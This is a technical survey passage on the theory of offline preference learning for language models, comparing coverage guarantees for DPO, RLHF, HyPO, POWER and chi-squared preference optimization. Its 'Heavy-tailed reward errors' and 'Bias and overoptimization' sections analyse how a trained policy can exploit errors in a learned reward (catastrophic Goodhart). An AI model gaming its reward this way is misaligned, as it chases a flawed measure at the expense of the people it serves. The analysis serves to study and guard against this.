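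A single-policy guarantee therefore bounds how much worse the trained policy can be than each alternative, and each bound depends only on how well the data cover that alternative. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1 against its own data, so the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the guarantee still holds against the best well-covered policy.

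The coefficient of the optimal policy is usually unknown. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nobody can compute it exactly from data, because it depends on the policy the algorithm is trying to find. The difficulty is slightly different for language models, because a developer can compute the reference probability of any given response but does not know which response is best.

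Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) applied the distinction to preference data. According to Huang and colleagues, they studied policies whose log probabilities are linear in known features of a response, up to normalisation. In this setting, the errors of RLHF and DPO scale with all-policy coverage, while a pessimistic algorithm needs only single-policy coverage. Zhan and colleagues (2023) also obtained single-policy results.

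Huang and colleagues consider these methods either too restrictive for large language models or too hard to implement faithfully. Counting, for example, helps little when almost every long response appears at most once.

### Why some coverage is unavoidable

No algorithm can avoid the first term of the decomposition, the error on the target itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a₀ probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the remainder. The reward is 1/2 for a₀ and 0 for a₃. Either a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns 0, or the other way round.

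A dataset of n preference pairs contains 2n responses. The probability that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears among them is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is 12% for n = 10 and approaches 13.5% as n grows. Such a dataset looks the same in both cases, so any policy an algorithm chooses from it earns an average reward of at most 1/2 across the two cases, while the best policy for each case earns 1. Pessimism cannot raise this limit, because the dataset contains no information about which case holds.

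The coefficient of a₁ is 2n, so it grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The coefficient of a₀ is only 2, and a pessimistic algorithm can do as well as a₀. A greedy algorithm may wrongly select a₂ as the good response and receive no reward.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove more generally that, for C* of at least 2, every algorithm loses at least an amount of order √(C*/N) on some problem, or a constant if that is smaller. Their pessimistic rule is therefore close to optimal in this range. With S unrelated prompts, an error of order S/N remains even at C* = 1, because some prompts may never appear in the data.

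When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data on average, and choosing the most frequent action works better, with an error that falls exponentially with N. For C* = 1.1 and 20 samples, the bound on the loss is about 0.00002. Data from a nearly deterministic policy is therefore very good to learn from if the policy usually takes the best action, and very poor if it rarely does.

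### The cost of a deterministic target

For a policy that always plays y*, the sum that defines the L1 coefficient has only one term, and C^π = 1/π_ref(y*). The theory therefore allows deterministic targets, and Rashidinejad and colleagues restrict their optimal policies to deterministic ones. The coefficient for such a target depends only on the probability that the reference policy gives y*, with no added penalty for the target's lack of entropy.

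If a trained policy becomes the next reference, the coefficients change. In the earlier example, this raised the coefficient for the policy that always answers B from 2.5 to 100, so the same average reward error under the new reference allows an error on B more than six times as large.

The coefficient can be extremely large for long responses. Suppose y* has 200 tokens and the reference gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole response is 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^-10, so the coefficient is about 1.4 billion and its square root is about 38,000. Even if a reward model has a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 under the reference, the bound on its error for y* is about 380, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

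Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this multiplication of ratios over steps the "curse of horizon". If the ratio at each step is at most C_A, the ratio over H steps can reach C_A^H. It stays moderate only when C_A exceeds 1 by an amount of order 1/H. For example, if each token had a probability of 0.995, the coefficient for the 200-token response would be only 2.7.

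In some problems, the structure of the states removes the exponential dependence on sequence length. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, where the data policy chooses uniformly at random. A deterministic target policy has a density ratio of 2^H over whole sequences of H steps, but only 2 for each state and action, because every sequence passes through the same state. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) likewise distinguishes a coefficient for single states and actions from one for whole trajectories, and notes that the gap can be exponential.

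In text generation, however, different beginnings never lead to the same state if each partial response counts as its own state. The state before the last token therefore contains the whole earlier response, so the density ratio at the last step equals the ratio for the full sequence.

The figure of 1.4 billion nevertheless overstates the difficulty of most tasks, because it prices one exact wording. Let G be the set of all responses that earn the same top reward, and let s be their total probability under the reference. Consider a target that samples from the reference but keeps only responses in G. Each has probability π_ref(y)/s, so

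C^π = Σ_{y in G} [π_ref(y)/s]² / π_ref(y) = 1/s.

If the reference gives a top response 20% of the time, this coefficient is 5. By Cauchy-Schwarz, no other policy on G has a smaller one. The spread-out target and the deterministic one earn the same reward, and a single-policy guarantee holds against both. The comparison with the spread-out target therefore gives the useful bound, because its coefficient is smaller.

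The trained policy may still be deterministic, because the guarantee concerns its reward, and a policy that always produces the same member of G loses no reward. Grouping doesn't help when s is tiny, as on a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, or when small differences in wording affect the reward.

### Conditions weaker than density ratios

Grouping works because some responses share a reward. Feature coverage extends this idea to responses with different rewards but related properties. According to *A Tutorial*, if the reward is linear in a list of features, the data must vary in every direction of the feature space. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix measures this variation. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan's guarantees depend on a coefficient of this type.

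Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, state a similar condition in terms of reward errors. A reward function's error here is its difference from the true reward, minus the average of that difference under the data policy. For every reward function that the model class can represent, the mean square of this error must be at most C times as large under the target policy as under the data policy. A bounded density ratio implies this condition, but the reverse is not true.

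Suppose the reward adds one amount if an answer is correct and another if it is polite. The data contain equal shares of answers with neither property, answers that are only correct, and answers that are only polite. A target policy whose answers are always both correct and polite has an infinite density ratio, since the data contain no such answers, yet C is only 8. This finite value depends entirely on the additive model. If politeness added more reward to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, the data would contain no information about the difference.

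The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues also restricts the learner by assuming that the log probabilities of all candidate policies stay within a fixed range, which excludes any policy that gives a response zero probability. The bound worsens as the loss function becomes flatter. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the range grows, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. In their small summarisation experiment, the squared loss did better.

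In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) keep single-policy coverage but drop the requirement that the data come from the reference policy. They prove that several preference methods, including DPO, can fail even when the best responses make up more than half of the data and the best policy is close to the reference in KL. In a problem with three responses, the methods lose more than 0.15 with probability at least 10%, however large the dataset, because a single comparison can make a rare, poor response look good.

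Their alternative, POWER, judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the recorded preferences reasonably well. Where comparisons are scarce, many reward functions fit, so the policy gets little credit for responses there. Following Zhan and colleagues, they measure rewards against a baseline, for which they suggest the distribution of preferred responses in the data. The objective also adds a weighted entropy,

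H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y),

where w(y) is one divided by the length of the response. The practical version combines a length-normalised preference loss with a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. π_ref does not appear in this loss.

The guarantee compares POWER with any policy that the data cover. The error falls as 1/√N and grows with the sum of the squared single-policy coverage coefficient and the comparison policy's weighted entropy. This entropy is zero for a deterministic policy, so determinism by itself again adds nothing to the bound. For policies that spread probability over many responses, the weights can greatly reduce the entropy term. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, ordinary entropy can reach about 10,800 nats, while the weighted version adds at most about 18.

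POWER finds the best policy in the problem above when the pessimistic term has enough weight. But it loses more than 0.2 in a second problem, where the reference already favours the best response and a few comparisons happen to go against that response. Single-policy coverage does not help here, because the data barely cover the good response and the guarantee does not account for what the reference already does well. Rashidinejad and Tian address this with dynamic labels, which gradually adjust the recorded preferences so that rarely compared pairs stop changing the model.

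In their tests, the combined method raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B base model on AlpacaEval 2 to 31.5%, compared with 18.5% for DPO. POWER without dynamic labels reached 29.6%, so most of the gain came from the objective. In one of the four training settings, χPO, Huang and colleagues' χ²-based method, scored higher than the combined method on Arena-Hard, with 35.8% compared with 34.8%. These benchmarks measure answer quality, not coverage, so the results support the method more directly than they support the theory behind it.

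## What a KL penalty guarantees when coverage is partial

Without pessimism, the bounds of offline reinforcement learning require data that cover every candidate policy. A KL penalty might weaken this requirement, because a policy far from the reference loses more to the penalty than it can gain in reward. Song and colleagues found that DPO and RLHF still need different amounts of coverage under this penalty. Their results concern the regularised objective J, which is the true reward minus β times the reverse KL. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference policy and that true rewards lie between −R and R.

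### How DPO can fit the data and still fail

Every policy π has an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, which DPO fits to the preferences. Song and colleagues assume this fit is good, with a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's responses. They then construct a policy that meets this condition but has J = −∞.

Suppose the reference produces y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.5 each and never produces y₃. The optimal policy π* never produces y₃ either. The constructed policy multiplies π*'s probabilities for y₁ and y₂ by exp(−√ε/β) and assigns the remainder to y₃. For β = 0.1 and √ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.905, so y₃ has probability 9.5%. The reverse KL is infinite because the reference never produces y₃. The ratio between y₁ and y₂ is the same as in π*, so the policy has the lowest possible DPO loss even with unlimited data. IPO can fail in the same way.

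Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs all-policy coverage. On a finite set of responses, however, their proof requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which an untruncated softmax model never assigns. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of 10^-20 and the two other responses had equal rewards, the same policy would have a reverse KL of about 4.1 nats and a penalty of only 0.4. The loss is infinite because the reference probability is exactly zero, but probability can shift towards responses that never appear in the data even when the reference probability is positive.

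One of their simulations shows this shift with 500 unrelated responses that had random rewards. The preference data covered half of them, and DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality. In a second simulation, 16 known features determined the reward of each of 100 responses, and the 50 responses in the data varied in every direction of the feature space. As in the additive example of the previous section, covering the features was enough for DPO to correctly raise the probability of the best response, which was not in the data.

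### Average accuracy and pointwise accuracy

The usual argument that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the implicit reward to be correct for every response. Song and colleagues call this unrealistic, because supervised learning controls only the average error on the data distribution. A mean squared error of ε still allows an error as large as √(ε/π_ref(y)) on a single response y.

For example, suppose the reference produces a response once in 10,000 samples and its implicit reward is 10 too high. The root-mean-square error is only 0.1. But at β = 0.1, an excess reward of 10 multiplies the response's odds by e^100, so the policy produces almost nothing else. If all true rewards are zero, the forward KL is about 91 nats, while the reverse KL is only 9.2. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that DPO's forward KL can be arbitrarily large. This failure occurs even though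 the reference has full support.

All-policy coverage does prevent it. If no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability, the DPO policy satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant · C · √ε.

The DPO policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the KL terms cancel, leaving the same two reward errors as in greedy reward maximisation. The proof changes measure for both responses at once, so C² appears under a square root. Since C is at least 10^470 for responses of 100 tokens, the theorem gives a sufficient condition but no usable error bound for a language model.

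### Bounded rewards keep RLHF inside a KL ball

RLHF has a separate reward model, and developers can clip or normalise its output. Suppose the learned reward r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′. The RLHF policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, and the reference pays no penalty, so

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂], and therefore KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

Song and colleagues derive the same bound from the closed-form optimum. The shorter argument here also applies to an imperfectly trained policy, if that policy scores no worse than the reference. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20 nats.

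The data then have to cover only the policies within this distance of the reference, a condition called KL-ball coverage. The loss in J is at most a constant times C_KL · √ε, where C_KL is the largest density ratio among these policies and ε is the reward model's mean squared error. C_KL is at most the coefficient for all policies, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse than the one for DPO and may be much better.

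The separation depends on the limit R′, because RLHF could fail as DPO does if the reward model could give y₃ an arbitrarily high reward. Song and colleagues consider such unbounded rewards unrealistic for reward models, but they see no natural limit on DPO's implicit reward. Both guarantees depend on how well the fixed reference covers the policies that training might produce, and neither sets a minimum probability for the learner's responses.

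### HyPO

DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one could discard every policy outside the KL ball. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) approximates this by adding a reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss. It estimates the penalty on fresh samples from the policy being trained, which need no preference labels or reward model.

In 2024, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries on the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. At 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a reverse KL of 49 nats, compared with 44.4% and 69 nats for DPO. At 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a reverse KL of 27 nats, compared with 42.2% and 45 nats for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO when they trained the larger model for five passes through the data instead of one.

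They then fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, HyPO kept the original model's score of about 8.1, while DPO lowered it to 7.75. On the summaries, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

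These results support a penalty on the learner's own samples, but the coverage bound cannot explain them. The average density ratio over the learner's responses is always at least exp(KL), which is about 2 × 10^21 for HyPO, with a KL of 49 nats, and 9 × 10^29 for DPO, with 69. Any error bound that contains a coefficient this large is uninformative for both methods.

### Small KL and enormous density ratios

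The density ratio can be enormous even when KL is small. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.1 to a response whose reference probability is 10^-20, and otherwise samples from the reference. Its reverse KL is

0.1 · log(10^19) + 0.9 · log(0.9) ≈ 4.3 nats,

while its density ratio for that response is 10^19. KL multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by the probability of the response, so both the logarithm and the factor of 0.1 shrink the contribution. No feasible dataset from the reference would contain the response. If the reward model overrates it by 1, the data cannot reveal the error, and the policy's expected reward is 0.1 too high.

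Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow like exp(KL/π(y)), so they separately assume that C_KL is reasonably small. This assumption is very strong for language. In the earlier example, a 100-token sequence had a reference probability of 10^-470. A policy that wrote this sequence 1.8% of the time would still lie within 20 nats of the reference, with a density ratio of more than 10^468. Restricting policies to the KL ball therefore lowers the worst-case coefficient by a factor of only about 50.

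The density ratio of the exact RLHF optimum is limited more tightly than that of the worst policy in the ball. It equals exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, which is at most exp(2R′/β) for every response. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) states the limit as exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, this is about 22,000, so the optimum could not have the ratio of 10^19 in the example. With rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 4.9 × 10^8, which is still too large for a useful bound unless the reward model's root-mean-square error is below about 2 × 10^-9. A trained policy that is only near the optimum can satisfy the KL limit and still exceed the limit on the density ratio.

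Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. The next section examines this conjecture using Huang and colleagues' four-response example.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The bound of 2R′/β does not apply when the reward is unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case by writing the learned reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential function of t. They prove that if the learned reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

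The construction makes very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reference policy obtains a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so that rewards above one million have a probability of 10^-18. A policy that raises this probability to 10^-5 and otherwise behaves like the reference gains at least about 10 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003 nats, although its density ratio on those responses is 10^13. If the reference's probability of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

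The closed-form optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising sum Z, the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy, is then infinite for every penalty strength β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The policy in the example differs from the reference in about one of every 100,000 responses. If true quality has a light tail, meaning that very high values are exponentially rare, these few responses barely move its average from the reference's, even as the learned reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

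The theorem for language models also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text. It proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. A bounded reward prevents the effect in the limit. Rewards over a finite set of texts are always bounded, so for real models "heavy-tailed" can only describe a very wide range of values. Clipping the reward can cause other errors, for example by removing a trading agent's incentive to avoid huge losses.

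They found little evidence of heavy tails in existing reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat with a larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Both sets of scores were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences that Starling rated highly, but the best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 7B-chat. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

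Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper bound. Independence is essential in a related model, where one selects responses whose learned reward exceeds a high cutoff. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error then averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come mostly from large errors on mediocre responses, so the average quality of the selected responses approaches zero as the cutoff rises, the same as without selection. Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to explain the overoptimization that other researchers have observed with apparently light-tailed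 reward models.

### Faster rates for the regularised objective

A KL penalty can nevertheless reduce the amount of data needed. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that for the policy π̂ that is optimal under a learned reward r̂,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π̃[(r̂ − r)²],

where π̃ is the optimal policy for some reward between r and r̂. The error appears squared because the penalty makes J curve downwards around its maximum, where small changes in the policy cost very little.

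With n samples, the mean squared error is typically of order 1/n, and so is the loss, while the earlier bounds gave 1/√n. If we ignore coverage and constants, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/(βε) samples instead of 1/ε². For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The new bound requires fewer samples only when ε is smaller than β.

The bound averages over π̃, which nobody knows in advance, so coverage still matters. The table compares ways of handling partial coverage. Every row bounds the regularised objective, and the sample sizes omit logarithms, constants and the size of the reward class.

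| Source | Who writes the responses | Coverage coefficient | Samples for a loss of ε in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, RLHF | Reference | C, the largest density ratio in the KL ball | C²/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Reference, then learner | D², over all responses | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024, second version | Reference, then learner | C, the largest density ratio in the KL ball | C/(βε) |
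| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Reference | D*², averaged over π* only | D*²/(βε) |

D² measures how large the squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions can be on a single response, relative to its average over the reference's responses. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D² is one divided by the smallest reference probability. If the reward is linear in d features, a well-chosen reference can reduce D² to order d.

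The 2024 method of Zhao and colleagues keeps D² out of the term that grows with 1/ε by collecting data twice. The first batch, sampled from the reference, makes the learned reward accurate to within β on every response. The policy trained on this reward generates the second batch. Its probabilities differ from those of π̃ by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55, so the second batch covers π̃ well. The learner's support now matters because the learner supplies data, but the accuracy from the first batch preserves that support. The method requires new human judgements of the learner's responses. With preference labels instead of numerical ratings, both terms also grow by a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward.

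In 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the second round by using pessimism. If the learned reward never exceeds the true one, the average squared error under π̃ is at most the average under π*, so only π* needs coverage. They also prove that for some problems, every algorithm needs samples in proportion to the largest density ratio of π*. These results leave open the conjecture about ordinary RLHF, which is not pessimistic. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) lists a bound for greedy sampling without pessimism, with an extra factor of exp(1/β).

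Ji and colleagues determine almost exactly how many samples are needed for S unrelated prompts with A possible responses each. If C is the largest density ratio of π*, the number is about SAC/(βε) when the penalty is strong and SAC/ε² when it is weak. The factor A arises under a strong penalty because π* spreads probability over many responses, and matching it requires accurate rewards for many of them. In language, A is enormous, so these rates are useful only if the reward class lets a model generalise from one response to another.

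*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains the 1/ε rate for a forward-KL penalty, also with single-policy coverage, and the slow rate again returns when the penalty is weak. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the learner collects all its own data, its total loss in the regularised objective over T rounds grows only logarithmically in T. This bound depends on the complexity of the reward class and contains no coverage coefficient for the reference.

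All these bounds translate into weaker statements about true reward. If π̂ is within ε of the maximum of J, then for any other policy π,

E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε + β KL(π‖π_ref).

For a policy that always gives one response y*, the KL is log(1/π_ref(y*)). In the earlier example of a 200-token response whose tokens each have a reference probability of 0.9, this is 21 nats. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 2.1, so it is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. If the reference produces some equally good response 20% of the time, the comparison policy can draw on all such responses, and the allowed loss falls to 0.16.

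Lowering β reduces this allowance but removes the fast rate. To guarantee a loss of about δ in true reward against y*, β must be about δ/log(1/π_ref(y*)). Substituting this β into the sample count 1/(βε) with ε = δ gives log(1/π_ref(y*))/δ², which is the slow rate.

### Misspecified reward and policy models

RLHF and DPO may also differ for reasons other than coverage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods when the models cannot represent the true reward or the optimal policy. It measures the regularised objective under the true reward and assumes unlimited preference data from the reference, so no coverage coefficient appears.

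If the policy and reward models are both flexible enough, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum. If only the policy model is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy that the model can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO finds the optimum and RLHF may not. If both are too limited, either method can produce the better policy, unless the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, in which case the results are equal.

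The reference still influences these results with unlimited data, because a limited model cannot fit every preference and the reference's probabilities determine which errors count most in the fit. Online DPO changes this weighting by collecting preferences on samples that can depend on the current learner. Shi and colleagues give an example where this change makes online DPO better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO. In another example, where only the policy model is too limited, online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling rule designed to approximate the RLHF objective.

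The predictions were tested on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with some layers frozen to limit the models. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the exact reward and the policy was partly frozen. Online DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was partly frozen.

Shi and colleagues also find a difference with finite data, even when both models can represent the truth. A DPO policy must learn how each token changes the prospects for the rest of the response, which depend on both the reward and the reference's probabilities. A reward that depends on only k of d features can therefore require a policy that depends on all d. In their two-token example with n comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward-learning method is at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, reward learning has the smaller bound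 only while n is below about d²/(k log d), which is about 29,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 5.

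## What a χ² penalty guarantees when coverage is partial

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can leave a policy with an enormous ratio. A χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues build this penalty into χ² preference optimization (χPO), a small modification of DPO, and prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage. Their bound is on the true reward, with no penalty subtracted, whereas most bounds in the previous section are on the regularised objective.

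### Why χ² fits the problem

If a learned reward r̂ has root-mean-square error ε under the reference, its average error under another policy π is at most √(C^π) · ε. For any β > 0, this product satisfies

√(C^π) · ε ≤ (β/2) · C^π + ε²/(2β),

because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The true reward of every policy therefore has a lower bound:

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − (β/2) · C^π − ε²/(2β).

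The coverage coefficient C^π equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence, and the last term of the lower bound is the same for all policies. Maximising the bound is therefore the same as maximising the learned reward minus β times the χ² divergence. This is a form of pessimism that does not require counting how often each response appears in the data.

KL cannot replace χ² in this argument. The earlier policy, which gave probability 0.1 to a response with reference probability 10^-20, has a KL of only 4.3 nats but a coverage coefficient of 10^18. With ε = 0.01, the bound on its reward error is 10 million, while its KL penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.43.

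*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), which analyses training a policy to imitate successful attempts, compares how much a policy can raise the probability of a rare response under a fixed limit on KL or χ² divergence. If the response has probability δ under the reference policy, its maximum probability under the new policy is of order 1/log(1/δ) with a KL limit and √δ with a χ² limit. For δ = 10^-12 and a limit of 1, the maximum is about 4.3% with KL and about 0.00014% with χ².

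The two penalties are nearly equal when the policy changes little. If the probability of one of two equally likely responses rises from 50% to 55%, both divergences are about 0.005. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which adds numerical ratings to DPO and also analyses a χ² version, observes that the difference stays small if the available policies cannot move far from the reference.

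### Deriving χPO

DPO works because one can recover the reward from the KL-optimal policy. The same step fails for a pure χ² penalty. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises E_π[r] − β χ² satisfies

π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, (r(y) − τ)/β),

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response with a reward below τ gets probability zero, even if the reference produces it often. The policy then shows only that the reward was at or below τ, not what it was.

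Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL penalty back. The mixed penalty is β times the sum of the χ² and KL divergences, and its optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = β φ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant, with φ(z) = z + log z.

The function φ is called the link function. Its slope, 1 + 1/z, grows without bound as z approaches zero, so removing the last of a response's probability always lowers the objective. The optimal policy therefore gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy does, and each policy again determines the rewards up to a constant.

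Substituting this formula into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the χPO loss for a stored pair:

−log σ(clip[β φ(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β φ(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]).

The clip keeps the estimated reward gap between −2R and 2R when true rewards lie between 0 and R. χPO differs from DPO only in this clip and the additional z in the link function. Suppose the reward gap is 1, β is 0.1, and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO fits this gap by making the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, while χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely.

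### A cap on large ratios, and zeros without KL

For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty never gives a response more than 1 + R/β times its reference probability. Under KL alone, this multiple can approach exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 under KL alone. At β = 0.01, the limits are 101 and about 2.7 × 10^43.

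The next table uses the three-response reference again, with rewards of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The same β gives a stronger penalty in the mixed version, so the table is useful for comparing the shapes of the policies but not for deciding which penalty is best.

| Response | Reference | KL only, β = 0.1 | χ² only, β = 0.1 | Mixed, β = 0.1 | χ² only, β = 0.01 | Mixed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
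| A | 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0 | 2 × 10^-17 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.00018 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 3 × 10^-39 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.967 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 1 | almost 1 |

At β = 0.1, the pure χ² penalty gives response B zero probability, although the reference produces it 40% of the time. At β = 0.01, it makes the policy exactly deterministic. The mixed penalty keeps all three responses possible, but only its KL term guarantees this. The guaranteed minimum probability of each response is roughly exp(−R/β) times its reference probability, which is about as low as under KL alone.

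χ² therefore protects against responses that the reference rarely or never produces. It does not preserve the responses that the reference does produce. Huang and colleagues' theorem holds equally well if one multiplies the KL term by any weight γ between 0 and 1, as long as γ is positive. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the floor from about e^-10 to about e^-100 of the reference probability, and the guarantee on reward barely changes.

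The cap limits concentration when the reference spreads its probability widely. If no response has a probability above one in a million under the reference, none has a probability above 11 in a million under the mixed optimum at β = 0.1. Such a policy cannot be close to deterministic, although it may still have lost most of the responses the reference could produce.

Both effects carry over when the trained policy becomes the next reference. Two stages, each with a cap of 11, allow a ratio of up to 121 against the original model. If the first stage used pure χ² and gave B zero probability, the second stage cannot recover B.

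### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for χPO rests on these assumptions:

- The n preference pairs are independent, and both responses in each pair come from π_ref.
- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R, where R is at least 1.
- π_ref gives every response positive probability.
- The set Π of candidate policies is finite and contains the exact optimum of the mixed objective at the chosen β. This condition is called realizability. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite sets.
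- For every policy in Π and any two responses to the same prompt, the values of βφ(π/π_ref) differ by at most V, where V is at least R.
- Training finds the policy in Π with the lowest χPO loss.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ then satisfies, for every policy π at once,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · [V e^(2R) √(C^π L/n) + β C^π + V² e^(4R) L/(βn)],

where J is the average true reward and L = log(|Π|/δ). The only coverage coefficient is that of the comparison policy π. If β suits this policy, the bound is of order V e^(2R) √(C^π L/n).

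The limit V restricts which policies the learner can consider. If any candidate policy gave a response zero probability, βφ would be −∞ and V would have to be infinite, so every candidate must have full support. A response's probability can still fall drastically under a small V. At β = 0.05, a policy that cuts a response to 10^-40 of its reference probability needs a V of only about 4.7, if some other response keeps its reference probability. Raising a response to 10^10 times its reference probability needs a V of about 500 million.

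The requirement of full support comes from the DPO-style loss, not from χ². Huang and colleagues also analyse χ²-RLHF, which fits an explicit reward model and then maximises its score minus a pure χ² penalty. This version has a similar guarantee without V, and its policies may give responses zero probability. To keep the penalty finite, the method replaces the ratio π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. With η = β/(8R), the largest penalty for a response is 8R, which still exceeds any reward the response could receive.

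### Bias and overoptimization

The proof treats r̂(y) = βφ(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) as a learned reward. Because the χPO loss is a Bradley-Terry likelihood, r̂ is accurate on average for pairs of responses from the reference. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in these reward differences. Another step shows that π̂ is the exact optimum for r̂ under the mixed penalty, which we can write as P(π). It follows that

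J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [√(C^π) · ε + P(π)] + [√(C^π̂) · ε − P(π̂)].

The first bracket contains the bias from penalising a good comparison policy. It depends only on how well the data cover π. The second bracket is the overoptimization error, which arises when π̂ exploits mistakes in r̂. Here P(π̂) is at least (β/2)(C^π̂ − 1), so by the inequality from the start of this section, C^π̂ cancels and the bracket is at most ε²/(2β) + β/2, however poorly the data cover π̂. With a KL penalty, the subtracted term can be far too small to cancel √(C^π̂) · ε.

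Collecting the terms gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π) · ε + (3/2)β C^π + ε²/(2β).

For C^π = 2 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.31 at β = 0.1, 0.05 at β = 0.01 and 0.07 at β = 0.001. A large β makes the policy too cautious, and a small β lets it exploit errors.

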